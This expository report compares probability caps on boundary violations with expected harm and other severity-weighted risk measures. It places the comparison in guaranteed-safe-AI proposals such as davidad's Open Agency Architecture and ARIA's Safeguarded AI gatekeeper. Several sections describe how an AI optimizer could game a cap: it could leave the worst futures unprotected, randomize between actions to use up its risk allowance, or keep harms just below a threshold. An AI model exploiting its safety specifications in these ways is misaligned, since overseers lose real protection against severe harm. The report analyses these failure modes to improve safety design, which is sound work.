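# Probability caps on boundary violations compared with severity-weighted measures of risk

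## Certified plans and the chance of crossing a boundary

A probability cap limits the chance that a plan causes any harm. Severity-weighted measures of risk also count how much harm would follow. The main ones are expected harm (the average over all outcomes), conditional value-at-risk (the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes) and the frequency–consequence criteria used for dams, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, which set lower frequency limits for accidents that would kill more people. A cap and a severity-weighted measure can give very different results, because a cap treats a plan that might bruise one person the same as a plan that might kill ten thousand if the chance of harm is equal.

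The disagreement matters somewhat in practice for AI safety, where some researchers want to let a powerful AI system carry out a plan only after a verifier has shown that the plan stays within an agreed limit. These proposals are called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) builds the approach from a world model, which describes the environment mathematically; a safety specification, which states what effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which supplies evidence that the AI meets the specification in that world model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, has run a programme on the idea, called Safeguarded AI, since 2024. The agency has compared the guarantees it wants with those that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

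### What counts as a boundary

A safety specification needs some account of harm that a computer can evaluate. In much of this literature, researchers try to base that account on the idea of a boundary, which the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch developed in a series of online essays. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a digital firewall and a national border. Each boundary separates an inside from an outside, and the inside has some claim to be left alone.

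Critch's essay *«Boundaries», Part 3a* formalizes the idea of a boundary as an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an interior from its surroundings, so anyone who already knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the interior by studying the outside world. The blanket is directed because some parts carry influence inward, as eyes and ears do, while others carry it outward, as hands do. It is approximate because no skin or border seals perfectly. In this model, a knife wound is an outside influence that reaches the interior without going through the usual channels.

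A boundary violation here means an event in which a plan's effects cross a protected limit around a person, group or system without consent. The definition includes consent because not every crossing is wrong. David Dalrymple (davidad), whose proposals gave the probability cap its usual form in this field, uses the example of surgery in the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024). A patient may agree to let a surgeon cut through the skin to remove a tumour, but an overzealous protector of boundaries would prevent the operation.

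Boundaries don't cover every harm. *Safety First*, a compilation of davidad's statements, includes a remark in which he expected the approach to keep people from dying of violence or pandemics, but probably not of cancer, because cancer grows inside the blanket. He also agreed in the dialogue that clean air and clean water would need their own requirements.

A more awkward difficulty is that the notion of crossing does not settle how much exposure counts as a violation. One reader of the dialogue asked how much of a toxin a person may feed to somebody else, and whether the carbon dioxide in one's breath is acceptable, or a little ethanol. Exhaled breath enters other people's lungs just as poison gas does, so somebody has to choose the dose at which crossing begins to count, and that choice is already a judgement about severity. The researchers also had not settled on one formal meaning for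 their terms. Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), an account of a workshop on the mathematics of boundaries, describes how participants each translated the shared vocabulary into a different formalism and spent their conversations negotiating what the words meant. The risk measures can still be compared, because the comparison needs only a rule for deciding when a violation has occurred and a number for how bad it was, and any of the competing formalisms could in principle provide both.

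### The Open Agency Architecture

The probability cap makes most sense as one part of a larger design. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad proposed splitting the work of a very capable AI into separate jobs: learning how the world behaves and what people want from it, using that knowledge to plan, and acting in real time. In an ordinary trained system, these all happen inside one network, where nobody can inspect them separately.

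The first job is to produce the world model. AI services that davidad called modellers draft formal descriptions of physical, biological and social processes, and human experts review the drafts much as programmers review each other's code. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), which davidad proofread, likens the intended model to a combination of Google Earth and the video games GTA-4 and Kerbal Space Program. Nobody can attach a trustworthy probability to everything in such a model, so it takes the form of a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. A plan must perform acceptably under every distribution in the set, which is stricter than requiring it to perform well on average but less strict than requiring it to survive every conceivable misfortune.

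Other services, the elicitors, help stakeholders write their requirements in the formal language of the world model. Some of them work adversarially, looking for courses of events that satisfy every requirement written so far but that people would hate. According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad meant to write most requirements as prohibitions on violating Markov blankets, with a few more describing the constructive task the AI should accomplish.

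In the next stage, planning, a reinforcement-learning system, which improves by trial and error, trains inside the world model and proposes policies (rules for what to do in each situation). A verified simulator searches for ways the current policy could go wrong and feeds them back into training. Model checking, an automated method for proving statements about how a system can behave, then establishes bounds on the policy's performance, with a proof certificate that a much simpler program can check.

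Several policies may remain, and stakeholders will rank them differently. A bargaining solver calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and picks a solution that is Pareto-optimal, meaning no alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Stakeholders then review the chosen policy and a forecast of what would happen without it, and use some collective procedure to decide whether to deploy it. The deployed policy runs for a limited time so that people can change course afterward.

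Severity could enter this design at more than one point. Stakeholders bargain over gains and losses that vary in degree, so a party that dreads large disasters can weight them heavily. A yes-or-no safety requirement instead removes plans from consideration, and later bargaining cannot change which plans it admits or excludes. Its exact form therefore deserves attention, even though davidad regarded the scheme as a research agenda and thought it only about 30% likely to work in time.

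### From graded features to a bound on probability

The 2022 post made the safety requirement a matter of degree. It relied on a conjecture that Davidad called the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, "deontic" referring to duties and prohibitions. The hypothesis is that finite trajectories (histories of the modelled world over a limited period) have a set of human-understandable features with values in (−∞, 0]. According to the hypothesis, if all of these features stay near 0, one can be reasonably confident of a high probability of existential safety, and keeping them there should be feasible with technology within scientific reach.

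In remarks collected in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023), davidad described a "night-watchman", a hypothetical AI that would only prevent people from making war on one another and guarantee them basic resources. He scored the absence of boundary violations as zero and violations as negative, with no lower limit, so a feature at −3 is worse than one at −1. In this early version, the night-watchman's overall score was the minimum over all citizens. It therefore depended on how badly the worst-treated person fared, but did not depend on how many people were treated that badly.

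Kolly and Segerie report an analogy that davidad used to defend the hypothesis. If we keep the sound pressure below 80 decibels, we can be confident that a listener's hearing is safe without understanding anything about music. The example suits its purpose, and it also shows how a graded quantity becomes a pass-or-fail test. Sound at 81 decibels and sound at 140 both fail, although only the latter is likely to injure an ear within moments.

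Davidad gave "1 catastrophic event per millennium" as an example of a reasonable risk threshold, which is a chance of about 0.001 per year if the risk is spread evenly over time. He was answering a worry that AI systems with strict safety requirements would either do nothing or force the world down a single least-harmful path. He thought doing nothing was the more likely failure, and argued that forcing the world down one path would constrain it far more than necessary to meet such a threshold. The threshold covers only catastrophic events and sets no limit on lesser harms. Another participant in the exchange doubted that meeting this threshold would be enough, because a specification never captures everything people care about, and most ways of avoiding the catastrophes the specification does describe might still be highly undesirable.

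By August 2023 the yes-or-no form had become more prominent. davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) proposes that the performance metric for a plan be bounded above and below, or simply record whether a catastrophe occurred. It also proposes that the score stop rising at some reasonable probability of success, such as 98%. davidad reasons that in an uncertain world an AI planner can nearly always make success a little more probable by acquiring more power, so a score that keeps rising with that probability keeps rewarding the planner for doing so. If the score stops rising at 98%, the planner gains nothing from further precautions beyond that point. This is a good reason to limit what the planner strives for, but it does not show that all catastrophes are equally bad, and davidad did not argue that they are.

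*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) turned the idea into a deployment test. Dalrymple contrasted it with present-day evaluations, in which a tester puts a finite list of questions to a model and releases it if the share of unsafe answers is small enough. He wanted the probability of an unsafe trajectory to be at most some percentage p for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. A "gatekeeper" would admit the AI system to its real environment only with a proof that this bound holds.

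For the specification itself Dalrymple gave a worked example. In slightly simplified notation it reads:

P( there is a person v such that Harmed(v) under AIController and not Harmed(v) under DoNothing ) < 10⁻⁴

Each scenario fixes everything uncertain, such as the weather, equipment failures and chance events in other people's lives. The calculation runs the world model twice for each scenario, once with the AI acting and once with it doing nothing. A scenario counts against the AI if at least one person is harmed in the first run but not in the second. The total probability of the scenarios that count against the AI must stay below one in ten thousand.

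One of the programme's suggested applications is an AI that balances an electricity grid. If a storm would have cut off a hospital whatever the AI did, the injured patients do not count. If the AI reroutes power so that ten patients are saved and an eleventh, who would have been safe, dies, the scenario counts in full, because the formula does not offset injuries against rescues. A scenario counts once whether it has one victim or a million, because the phrase "there is a person" is either true or false.

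All judgement about severity therefore has to go into the predicate Harmed. Elsewhere in the thesis, Dalrymple wrote of bounding the probability of "significantly unsafe consequences", which suggests that he expected the definition to exclude trivial harms. A higher threshold does that, but it still treats all harms above it the same. Dalrymple also thought other formats were possible. In the accessible edition of the thesis, he directed readers to work by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern on quantifying harm, and one of the programme's funding calls expressed interest in societal risk curves, which relate the frequency of accidents to their death tolls.

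Nora Ammann, the programme's present director, has since rewritten its thesis. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann gives two reasons for the change: AI had advanced faster than the original plan assumed, and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme cancelled its machine-learning arm and moved the £18 million set aside for it into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The new version keeps an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to doing nothing, as an example of what a specification might look like. Ammann leaves acceptable levels of risk for affected people to deliberate over, so the format remains open to revision.

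### Harm as a distribution, and five plans

Comparing a cap with its alternatives requires considering how much harm a violation causes, as well as whether one occurs. Let L be the harm that a plan causes over a stated period, here one year. L is a random quantity that equals zero if the plan violates no boundary and is otherwise a positive number that grows with the damage. It may include only harm that inaction would have avoided, as in Dalrymple's formula. The distribution of L lists the possible amounts of harm with their probabilities. Severity means the size of L when a violation occurs.

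A convenient way to display the distribution is the exceedance probability P(L ≥ n), the chance that harm reaches n or more. It can only fall or stay level as n rises, since every outcome with harm of at least 100 is also an outcome with harm of at least 10. For any positive n it splits into two factors:

P(L ≥ n) = P(L > 0) × P(L ≥ n, given L > 0)

The first factor is the chance of any violation, and the second describes severity. A probability cap restricts only the first. If a credal set replaces the single distribution, each n has a range of exceedance probabilities, and a cautious verifier would use the top of that range.

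This report tests each measure on the same five hypothetical plans. Each plan runs for one year and has zero harm with any probability not listed in the table.

| Plan | Possible harm | Chance during the year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.001 |
| B | 10,000 | 0.001 |
| C | 1 | 0.1 |
| D | 10,000 | 0.00001 |
| E | 1; 10; 100; 1,000; 10,000 | 0.09; 0.009; 0.0009; 0.00009; 0.00001 |

A unit of harm can stand for one minor injury or one death. The choice affects how alarming the plans look and matters for any criterion that counts deaths, but it doesn't change the ratios between the plans. If a unit is a minor injury, A might be a warehouse robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of bruising a worker. B has the same chance of causing ten thousand such injuries at once. Both coincidentally match the yearly frequency of davidad's one event per millennium, though only B resembles the kind of event he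 had in mind. C has the same small harm as A but is a hundred times more likely to cause it, while D has the same large harm as B but is a hundred times less likely to cause it.

E is closer to the way many real hazards behave, with frequent mishaps, occasional serious accidents and, very rarely, a disaster. Its chances look odd because each level of harm in the table is ten times the one before, and the chance of at least that much harm (the exceedance probability) is a tenth as large. For example, the chance of harm of at least 100 is 0.0009 + 0.00009 + 0.00001 = 0.001, and the chance of harm of at least 1,000 is 0.00009 + 0.00001 = 0.0001.

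## Capping the probability of any violation

A probability cap requires that

P(L > 0) ≤ ε

where ε is a limit that people have agreed in advance, such as 0.01. Harm enters the formula only through the comparison with zero.

Engineers in control theory and reinforcement learning call this requirement a joint chance constraint. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a requirement that the probability of a system entering an unsafe state at least once during a run stay at or below a threshold. The constraint is "joint" because it covers the whole run, which makes it much stricter than the same limit on each moment. A robot with a 0.1% chance of hitting somebody in any given minute has, if the minutes are independent, about a 38% chance of doing so at least once in an eight-hour shift. Yi, Lu and Wu (2026), in *On the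 Optimal Deterministic Policy Learning in Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, give the usual reason for such constraints, which is that many real systems must keep unsafe events very improbable as well as perform well on average.

With ε = 0.01, plans A, B and D pass, while C and E fail because each has a 0.1 chance of causing harm. The cap admits B, which may cause 10,000 units of harm, and rejects C, which can cause at most one. No other value of ε would fix this, because any cap high enough to admit C also admits B, and A and B pass or fail together at every value.

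Plan E fails mainly because of its smallest harms. Its chance of a violation is 0.1, and 0.09 of that is the chance of a single unit of harm. If an engineer eliminated those one-unit harms and changed nothing else, the remaining chances (0.009, 0.0009, 0.00009 and 0.00001) would add up to exactly 0.01. The plan would then pass, with the same chance of a 10,000-unit disaster as before.

### The cap as a value-at-risk limit and as an average

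Value-at-risk, or VaR, became the standard measure of market risk in banking during the 1990s. The VaR of a plan at level 1−ε is the smallest amount x for which P(L ≤ x) is at least 1−ε. At the 99% level, it is the smallest amount that harm has at most a 1% chance of exceeding.

Since harm is never negative, the lowest possible VaR is zero. VaR at level 1−ε is zero exactly when P(L ≤ 0) ≥ 1−ε, or equivalently when P(L > 0) ≤ ε. A probability cap of 1% is therefore the same rule as requiring the 99% VaR to be zero. The 99% VaR is 0 for plans A, B and D, and 1 for plans C and E. Plan E's harm is at most one unit with a probability of exactly 0.99, so its rarer outcomes, which reach 10,000 units, don't affect its 99% VaR.

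The cap is also a limit on an average. Let I equal 1 if a plan causes any harm and 0 if it causes none. The average of I over all outcomes is P(L > 0), so a probability cap is an expected-harm limit with every positive amount of harm replaced by 1. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a safe run as the average of a product in which each step contributes a 1 if the system is in a safe state and a 0 otherwise. One unsafe step makes the product zero, and further unsafe steps cannot lower it.

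Adding up the unsafe steps instead of multiplying gives the expected number of unsafe steps in a run. This number is at least as high as the probability of any unsafe step, so a designer who keeps it below ε has also met the cap. As Wachi and colleagues explain, the joint constraint is hard to optimize directly, and some researchers use the expected count as a conservative substitute. The count also reflects one aspect of severity, since ten steps in a danger zone add ten times as much to it as one step.

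Chen and Paternain nonetheless prefer to cap the probability of any violation in safety-critical work. A limit on the cumulative amount of violation can allow violations in every run if they are small enough. A robot with a budget of five unsafe steps per run, for example, may strike a bystander once in each run and still comply. A 1% cap would rule this out. The cap loses this advantage when the budget is below ε, because meeting the budget then guarantees meeting the cap.

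### What an optimizer does with the allowance

A verifier that checks one fixed plan against a cap does nothing to make the plan worse. The trouble starts when an optimizer searches through a very large number of plans for the most beneficial one that passes. A common method, which Chen and Paternain also use, attaches a price λ to violations and looks for the plan with the highest value of

expected benefit − λ × P(L > 0)

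The method raises the penalty λ when violations are more frequent than the limit allows and lowers it when they are less frequent. Every scenario with a violation receives the same penalty, whether the harm is 1 or 10,000.

An AI might manage an electricity grid under a 1% cap on the yearly probability of any harmful blackout. It can prevent small local failures cheaply, but protecting the grid against a storm with a 0.5% yearly chance requires expensive reserve plant. The storm's probability fits within the cap, so the cheapest compliant plan prevents enough local failures and leaves the grid unprotected against the storm. The AI also has no reason to limit the damage if the storm comes, because a blackout on one street counts the same as a blackout across the region. If selling existing reserves would raise the grid's income without adding to the number of blackout scenarios, the AI would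 sell them.

An optimizer can also exploit a whole-run cap if its actions can depend on the past. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) allows policies to depend on a record of the run so far as well as on the present state, since the constraints concern the whole run. This is sensible, because a system that has used up most of its safety margin should behave more carefully. But the record would also show when a violation has already occurred, and from then on the cap provides no incentive for care.

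*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) models an investor who maximizes the expected utility of wealth at a future date while keeping the probability of finishing below a fixed floor at or under α. Finishing below the floor is the violation, and α is the cap on its probability. The paper compares this investor with one who faces no limit and with a portfolio insurer, who must finish at or above the floor in every possible future.

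When markets do well, the capped investor behaves much like the unconstrained one. When markets do moderately badly, the investor has bought enough protection to finish exactly at the floor. The rule allows a shortfall with probability α, and protection is most expensive in the worst futures, so the investor complies in the cheapest way by leaving the worst α of futures unprotected. Neither the investor's tastes nor starting wealth affects which futures these are. Paying for protection in the middle range leaves the capped investor poorer in the worst futures than someone who never tried to manage risk.

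The investor may also gamble. If the market has fallen but the floor is still within reach, the capped investor holds more stock than the unconstrained one, because a large holding offers a chance of getting back above the floor.

In the numerical cases that Basak and Shapiro report, where the floor is 90% of initial wealth, the capped investor's losses in the worst futures are only 1% to 10% larger than the unconstrained investor's. An investor who has to limit the expected size of losses below the floor buys partial protection even in those futures, and the capped investor often loses two to ten times as much as that investor. For the more cautious investors with a three-month horizon, however, the difference between these two constraints is only a few per cent.

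How far this result applies to AI depends on the costs of prevention. The optimizer abandons the worst outcomes first only if they are the most expensive to prevent, which seems likely for storms and pandemics but need not hold for every hazard. The result also depends on the market model. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) added sudden price jumps and found that the investor moved towards insuring the whole portfolio, which reduced the problem. davidad's proposal to limit a planner's score would also help, but only once the score reaches the limit.

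An optimizer can also use its risk allowance by randomizing between actions. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that, under fairly mild assumptions, an optimal policy for a chance-constrained problem can choose between two actions in each state by tossing a possibly biased coin. If each action is a point on a graph of reward against risk, tossing a coin between two actions gives an average risk and reward on the line between their points. When a high-reward action slightly exceeds the permitted risk and a safer action is well within it, a mixture can use the allowance exactly and give a higher average reward than any single permitted action.

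In the demonstration, a moving point had to reach a goal while keeping its probability of entering danger zones to 17%. The direct route ran between the zones and was too risky to take every time, so the best policy without a coin flip always went round the side and earned a mean reward of 0.87. The policy with a coin flip sometimes took the direct route and sometimes a more cautious detour, and earned 1.83 at the same 17% violation rate. Its advantage lasted until the limit reached about 22%, when the policy without a coin flip could take the direct route too. Flipping a coin helps only where reward rises at an increasing rate as the permitted risk grows, and an optimal policy never needs it when the limit is zero.

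Plan C exceeds the cap on its own, but it passes if the AI carries it out with a probability of one in ten and otherwise does nothing, because the chance of harm falls from 0.1 to 0.01. That may be acceptable when the harm is a bruise. But an action certain to kill ten thousand people also passes if the AI takes it with a probability of one in a hundred and otherwise does nothing.

Shen and colleagues show that randomizing can also be optimal under a limit on expected cumulative violations, so it is not peculiar to probability caps. A limit on expected harm would reduce the permitted probability of taking an action in proportion to the harm it causes, whereas a cap of one in a hundred permits the same probability for an action certain to cause a bruise as for one certain to cause a massacre.

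A regulator could forbid the coin, or require the plan to meet the cap after the coin has landed. The second rule would also apply to what *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) calls a mixed policy, in which the controller draws one fixed policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. Yi and colleagues study the best policies that use no randomness. Either rule would block the lottery over a massacre but still allow plan B, because its uncertainty comes from the world.

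### Where a violation begins

Under a cap, severity matters only in deciding what counts as a violation, and exhaled breath and trace toxins show how hard that is to decide. The economist David Friedman raised the same difficulty with his fellow libertarians, many of whom hold that nobody may invade another person's body or property without consent. The Mises Institute's *Property Rights and the Pollution Problem* recounts that he asked them about trespass by single photons and single molecules of carbon dioxide. Anyone who turns on a light sends photons onto the neighbours' land. In *The Machinery of Freedom*, Friedman (1995) concedes that a principle under which nobody may breathe is not illogical, but he doubts that many people would accept it.

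A probability cap has the same problem. If one molecule of exhaled carbon dioxide counts as a violation, then P(L > 0) is practically 1 for any plan that involves a human worker, and no useful value of ε permits such a plan. If effects up to a threshold t count as no harm, the cap becomes P(L > t) ≤ ε, which is the same as requiring that the VaR at level 1−ε be at most t. The table gives P(L > t) for the five plans at three thresholds.

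| Plan | P(L > 0) | P(L > 1) | P(L > 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |

With the threshold at 0 and ε at 0.01, plans C and E fail. Raising the threshold by one unit lets all five plans pass at the same ε. Two committees could agree on the facts and the acceptable probability, yet reach opposite decisions on C and E because only one counts a bruise as a violation.

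An optimizer might exploit the threshold that defines a violation by keeping many people's exposure to a toxin just below it. Suppose a specification counts a person as harmed only if a factory's emissions give that person more than 10 micrograms of a metal in a year. A plan that gives one person 10.1 micrograms has one violation, while a plan that gives a million people 9.9 micrograms each has none. If the metal does some damage at every dose, the second plan is probably far worse. A lower threshold would count more of the damage, but it would also count exposures that people accept every day, so the cap would reject ordinary activity as well as the factory's emissions.

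The threshold also determines whom the cap protects. *Benign Boundary Violations*, an online essay on social norms, distinguishes the limits individuals would set for themselves from the line society draws for everyone. More sensitive people are often told they are overreacting when a permitted action hurts them. Under an air pollution limit that suits healthy adults, an asthmatic child may struggle to breathe even though no violation is recorded.

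Libertarian writers have tried to answer Friedman without giving up the idea of a boundary. Lester, who criticizes Walter Block's replies to these puzzles, discusses carbon dioxide and radio waves in terms of how liberty can be maximized. Maximizing involves degrees, so this approach, though it seems reasonable, doesn't fit a rule that only distinguishes crossing from not crossing. The world model can't supply the threshold by itself either. When asked whether he aimed to formalize something moral, davidad agreed that he did, to a first approximation, and he expected humans to help build the model's account of what exists.

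### The case for the cap

Even so, a probability cap has advantages that a severity-weighted measure has trouble matching. Most obviously, it needs no common scale of harm. A verifier doesn't have to decide how many broken arms equal one death, or whether losing a wetland is worse than the theft of a million medical records. People who disagree about those comparisons might still agree that all of these are violations, and that a plan should have less than a 1% chance of causing any of them.

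Friedman gives a good reason not to overrate this advantage. He observes that people compare harms all the time without a precise method. Courts set damages for a broken arm, and someone who gives ten dollars' worth of food to a family whose house has burned down, rather than to a random millionaire, has judged who needs it more. He also argues that anyone who wants to minimize coercion would face very similar problems in measuring it. A cap has these problems too, because a drafter who sets separate thresholds for toxins, noise and loss of privacy has to decide which exposures deserve equal treatment. That requires comparisons at the thresholds, though fewer than a full scale of harm would. Above the thresholds, the cap gives every violation a weight of 1, which is itself a scale, and very few people would defend that scale if it were stated explicitly.

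The cap is also simple to audit. An inspector reviewing simulated runs, or the record of a deployed system, only has to check whether each run violated the boundary and compare the proportion of violations with the published cap. The developer can't improve the result by arguing that an injury was less serious. The cap also doesn't use severity estimates, which are often least reliable for the worst events. If experts disagree about whether plan B would harm ten thousand people or ten million, its probability of causing harm is still 0.001.

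This is a strong argument where estimates of severity are little better than guesses. It is weaker where even a rough estimate would reveal a large difference, because an inspector who can't tell ten thousand from ten million can still tell that both are far more than one. The cap is also simple to check but can be hard to train for. Chen and Paternain report that when a learning system tries to improve its probability of a wholly safe run, the estimates that guide it are so noisy that training can become very slow or fail, especially over long runs. They instead score overlapping stretches of consecutive safe steps, a compromise between counting individual steps and judging the whole run. In tests on simulated balls and cars, this gave a better balance of reward and safety than either extreme. A developer can train a policy this way and still have an auditor check the finished policy against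 the plain cap.

A more philosophical defence is that crossing a boundary is wrong regardless of how much damage it does. *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, a libertarian article from 1982, describes tort and criminal law as prohibitions on invading other people's property rights, meaning the spheres in which each person is free to act. On this view, a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs the patient even if the operation succeeds. A cap on violations would count this wrong, which a measure that only adds up damage would miss.

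The defence works against measures that ignore consent, but it doesn't justify giving all violations equal weight. Theft and murder are both wrong, and legal systems punish murder more heavily. The cap also ignores the number of boundary crossings, since it limits only the probability of at least one. If each unit of harm in plan B is an injury to a different person, B's bad outcome contains ten thousand crossings and A's contains one. Someone who cares only about crossings should still regard B as worse, but the cap treats the two alike. It's also unclear why someone who thinks crossings are absolutely forbidden should tolerate a 1% chance of one, a problem about risk and rights that Robert Nozick raised in political philosophy.

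Friedman gives rights great weight but doesn't treat them as absolute. He would steal a hundred-dollar device if that were the only way to stop an asteroid from killing everyone. As a sheriff, he would not frame an innocent man to stop a mob from lynching three or four others, but he might do it to save a million. These answers depend on the stakes, so a rule about boundary violations that ignores the stakes can't reproduce them.

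The cap works best when people draw the boundary only around catastrophes. Suppose a violation means harm above 5,000 and ε is 0.0001. As the last column of the table shows, B fails and the other four plans pass, a much more sensible result than the one at the start. Small injuries no longer count toward the cap, and nobody has to decide whether trivial acts such as breathing are violations.

The improvement follows from bounds on expected harm. If every violation causes between m and M units of harm, the expected harm from violations lies between m × P(violation) and M × P(violation). Comparing plans by P(violation) alone can therefore misjudge their relative expected harm by a factor of at most M/m. For the five plans with the boundary at zero, that factor is 10,000. If the boundary encloses only events that would kill most of humanity, the factor is close to 2, so a cap loses very little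 by leaving severity out.

Most definitions of catastrophe are much broader than that. If the word covers anything that kills more than 5,000 people, a chemical disaster and a global pandemic count equally, and the cap does not favor the smaller one. A plan certain to kill 4,999 people would also pass, because its probability of violation is zero. Excluding it would require another limit, such as separate caps for several levels of severity.

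## Expected harm

Expected harm has no threshold at which victims begin to count, because every outcome contributes in proportion to its size. An analyst multiplies the harm in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

E[L] = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + …

Multiplying the chance of any violation by the average severity of a violation gives the same number.

| Plan | Chance of a violation | Average severity of a violation | Expected harm |
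|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| B | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.00001 | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.46 |

Plan B has the highest expected harm, 10,000 times that of plan A, although a cap on violations could not distinguish the two. A limit of one unit of expected harm a year rejects B and admits the other four plans. Expected harm also better reflects how much an engineer improves plan E by eliminating its one-unit harms. That change was enough to bring E under a 1% cap on violations, but it lowers E's expected harm only from 0.46 to 0.37, because each of the five severity levels contributes about a fifth of the total.

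Plans C and D both have an expected harm of 0.1. C has a one-in-ten chance of causing a single unit of harm, perhaps a scratch, while D will almost certainly harm nobody but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing ten thousand units at once. Many people would not be indifferent between them, but the tie has some justification. If ten thousand people are equally exposed and each unit of harm falls on a different person, everyone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of suffering one unit under either plan, so nobody has a selfish reason to prefer C to D. Anyone who still prefers C must think it matters that the harms in D arrive together, which raises the separate question of whether deaths should count in proportion to their number.

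### Minimizing, limiting and trading

Proposals to use expected harm may refer to any of three rules, which can select different plans. One rule is to minimize expected harm by choosing the plan with the lowest score, whatever good the others would do. Among the five plans, that is A. If L includes only harm that inaction would have avoided, doing nothing scores zero and no plan can score lower, so minimization is useful mainly for choosing how to carry out a task that people have already settled on.

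A limit requires E[L] ≤ d for some budget d, and the planner can choose the most beneficial plan that complies. A trade-off has no fixed budget, and the planner maximizes benefit − λ × E[L], where λ is the weight given to each unit of harm. Suppose λ is 1, B has a benefit of 50 and an expected harm of 10, and D has a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of 0.1. A limit of one unit rules out B regardless of its benefit. Under the trade-off, B scores 40 and D scores 0.9, so the planner prefers B.

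Reinforcement learning blurs this distinction because it usually enforces a limit on expected cost with the same kind of adjustable penalty λ that it uses for a probability cap. Here λ is a tuning parameter, not a judgment about how much weight an injury deserves. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that, with neural networks, this method doesn't guarantee that the final policy meets the limit.

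Anyone making a real trade-off has to justify the value of λ. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how maritime regulators adopted aviation's ratio of benefits to fatalities, using company revenue to estimate the benefits. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, since revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. They also think regulators should weigh benefits when setting a limit, even if they ignore benefits when applying it. A fixed limit on expected harm may therefore rest on an earlier trade-off that perhaps nobody wrote down.

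### What the calculation requires

To calculate an average, the analyst needs to put every kind of harm on one scale. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which argues that AI companies should share minimum safety thresholds, measures cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties. An official value for a statistical life could convert one into the other, but the paper leaves the casualties unconverted because the exchange rate is contestable. It compares both measures with California's SB-53, a law on advanced AI that defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. Treating those two figures as equivalent would imply about $20 million per victim, with a serious injury counted the same as a death, though the legislators may not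 have intended an exchange rate.

Measuring harm in deaths or money leaves no obvious place for loss of liberty, or for a government losing control over an AI system before anyone has died or lost money. An analyst can assign such events a number, but it will mostly reflect the analyst's values. Koessler and colleagues accept that it is hard to agree on the value of a life, of future generations or of the environment, but argue that AI companies already make these judgements implicitly whenever they release a system. This is a fair reason to make the judgements openly, though it gives no reason to expect agreement.

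The average must also be finite. In plan E, the exceedance probability falls tenfold with each tenfold rise in severity, so each additional level adds about 0.09 to the expected harm. If the pattern continued up to ten billion units, the expected harm would rise from 0.46 to 1. If it continued forever, the expected harm would be infinite, even though the chance of any violation would still be only 0.1. Harms with this kind of distribution are called heavy-tailed. Deaths today cannot exceed the number of people alive, but the expected harm still depends on how far below that limit the analyst thinks the pattern stops. If the analyst also counts future generations, the limit is far higher, or there may be none.

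An infinite average is useless for comparing plans. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) discusses the St Petersburg gamble, in which the prize doubles each time its probability halves, so every possible prize adds the same amount to an endless sum. A half chance of playing has the same infinite expected value as playing for certain. Likewise, halving the probability of a plan with infinite expected harm would not improve its score. The paper proposes a richer set of infinite numbers in which half the chance does get half the value. This requires either allowing infinitely small probabilities or giving up the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, under which any outcome between a better and a worse one is exactly as good as some mixture of the two.

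Finally, the analyst needs severity estimates for events that nobody has observed. A cap can ignore the dispute over whether plan B would harm ten thousand people or ten million, but the expected harm is 10 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes risk modelling for advanced AI as immature compared with other safety-critical sectors, with little or no historical data on improbable, severe harms. Analysts can question experts in a structured way instead, but researchers have barely studied how well this works for AI.

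### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people alive adds eight expected deaths to a plan's score, which seems reasonable. But if the imagined harm grows faster than its probability shrinks, a scenario that almost nobody believes can outweigh everything else in the sum. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) describes the equivalent problem for benefits, where a person should give up enormous good in the present for an astronomical payoff with a probability of around 10⁻³⁰. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) states the version for harms, that however bad an outcome is, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. Under a limit on expected harm, one such scenario could rule out every plan. In a trade-off, it could be weighed against an equally speculative benefit, and the decision would depend on which of the two unverifiable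 scenarios was assigned larger numbers.

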